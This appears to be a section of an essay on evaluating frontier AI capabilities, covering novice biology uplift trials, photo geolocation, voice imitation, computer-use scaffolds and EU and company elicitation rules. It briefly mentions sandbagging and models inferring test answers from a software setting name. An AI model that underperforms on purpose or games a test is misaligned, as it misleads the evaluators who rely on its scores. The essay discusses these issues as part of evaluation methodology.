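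Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a moderate one.

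Participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether images help, because participants whose cells were dying may have had more reason to photograph them.

The low completion rates are consistent with the high VCT scores, because in VCT an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen a relevant picture and formulated the question. In the trial, a beginner had to do all of this and then judge the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A test score can therefore overstate what a novice can get from a model, even when it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

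### Do test scores overstate the risk?

The trial is the strongest evidence for the view that test scores exaggerate real-world danger. Its conditions were in some ways easier than reality, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

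Developers have found faults in their own tests too. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of genetic design because its grader may pass designs that would not work in practice. The grader may also reject some that would, so scores can be too high or too low. OpenAI found that some versions of its model had inferred the number of correct answers to each question in a protein test from the name of a software setting. That hint could raise a score without any knowledge of proteins.

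AI Frontiers, however, argues that even limited help matters when hundreds of millions of people can get it, because the small number of skilled people has so far kept the risk low. This argument depends on how much help an ordinary user actually gets, which VCT can't measure. Hong and colleagues estimate this for the models of mid-2025, but they warn against treating their estimate as the worst case, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the effect.

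More skilled users may already get much more from a model. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, biologists and specialists in using language models worked together to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalist biologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. There were only five teams, and none worked without AI, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model added.

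The evidence from novices is compatible with that from trained teams, because the same VCT score can overstate the help a beginner gets and understate what a well-equipped team could achieve.

### Locating a photograph

A model that can work out where someone took a photograph could help a stalker find a person's home. In 2023, Haas, Skreta and colleagues measured this ability in PIGEON, a specialised model trained on images from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street scenes. PIGEON placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the true location and won all six games against one of the world's best players. The result shows that an ordinary street scene often contains enough information to identify the area, but it is old and doesn't show what today's general models can do.

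To find an exact address rather than just the right area, the model might need to read a street sign or a number like the one beside the green door, so a test can miss this ability for the same reasons it can miss the ability to read that number. A test can also overstate the ability if the image file contains the camera's coordinates, so a tester should remove them first.

System cards also contain image tests that measure a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. For Astra, OpenAI combined pictures with requests that OpenAI's rules forbid and measured how often the model responded safely. A high score shows that the model usually declines such requests, which is no evidence that it lacks the ability to fulfill them.

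### Imitating a voice

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, reported an early example involving sound that is now mainly of historical interest. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally continued in a voice resembling the user's own. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier to detect when the output used any other voice.

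The model could evidently imitate a voice from a short conversation, although nobody had asked it to. A tester who had requested an imitation and been refused might have recorded the ability as absent. The classifier blocks the imitation but doesn't remove the ability from the model's weights, so an assessment of stolen weights would have to assume that a thief could use the ability.

### Operating a computer

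In computer use, a model typically receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The scaffold determines what else it receives, what it can remember and how long it can work. On OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of desktop tasks, changing the scaffold roughly doubled the scores of two models, both now long obsolete. GPT-4V completed 5.3% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also received a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. Agent S, a scaffold that added planning and a memory of earlier tasks, raised GPT-4o's score from 11.2% to 20.6%.

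Current models complete most tasks in a newer version of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could attempt a task almost twice in 75 minutes, so the difference between the two models under an equal time limit may be larger than 7 points.

OpenAI also updated its scaffold, Codex, when it released Astra. On another benchmark, the new model and scaffold together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the scaffold, so we can't tell how much an older model would gain from it. A better scaffold also doesn't help on every test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on a difficult text-only biology test with and without Codex.

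If a freely available program could give a model a description of the screen along with the screenshots, a low score with screenshots alone is poor evidence that the model couldn't commit fraud through ordinary office software.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed written requirements on elicitation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

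The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model, for instance through sandbagging. The methods it mentions include more computation, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Companies must put in at least as much effort as realistic malicious users could, and must test the model with tools that match those it will have in use. They must also leave a safety margin for possible under-elicitation, which is the role of $g$ in the inequality above.

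The code's list of capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk includes processing images, audio and video, and using a computer, but its passage on elicitation has no specific requirements for them. A company could test many prompts and tools and still give the model photographs too small to read. One could argue that this falls short of the state of the art, but a requirement to report the image size and whether the model could crop images would be easier to check.

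The companies' own frameworks are similarly general. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for the best available scaffolds and a model version that hardly ever refuses test questions. Astra gave 16 refusals or evasive answers on a 60-question test, which falls short of that standard, although counting them as correct errs on the side of caution. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing models without safety training and accounting for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts available to a realistic attacker.

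Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google said it seeks to equip models with suitable scaffolds during testing and may lower the score that triggers an alert if its safety buffer becomes too small. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation as the four main areas of risk.

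All three companies define their main risk categories by the harm rather than the kind of input. This makes sense, because a weapon is equally dangerous whether the instructions for it came from a photograph or from text. It also means an ability involving images or sound gets this level of scrutiny only if it contributes to one of the listed harms. Troubleshooting a virology experiment from a photograph does, but finding a stranger's house from a photograph does not clearly fit any category.
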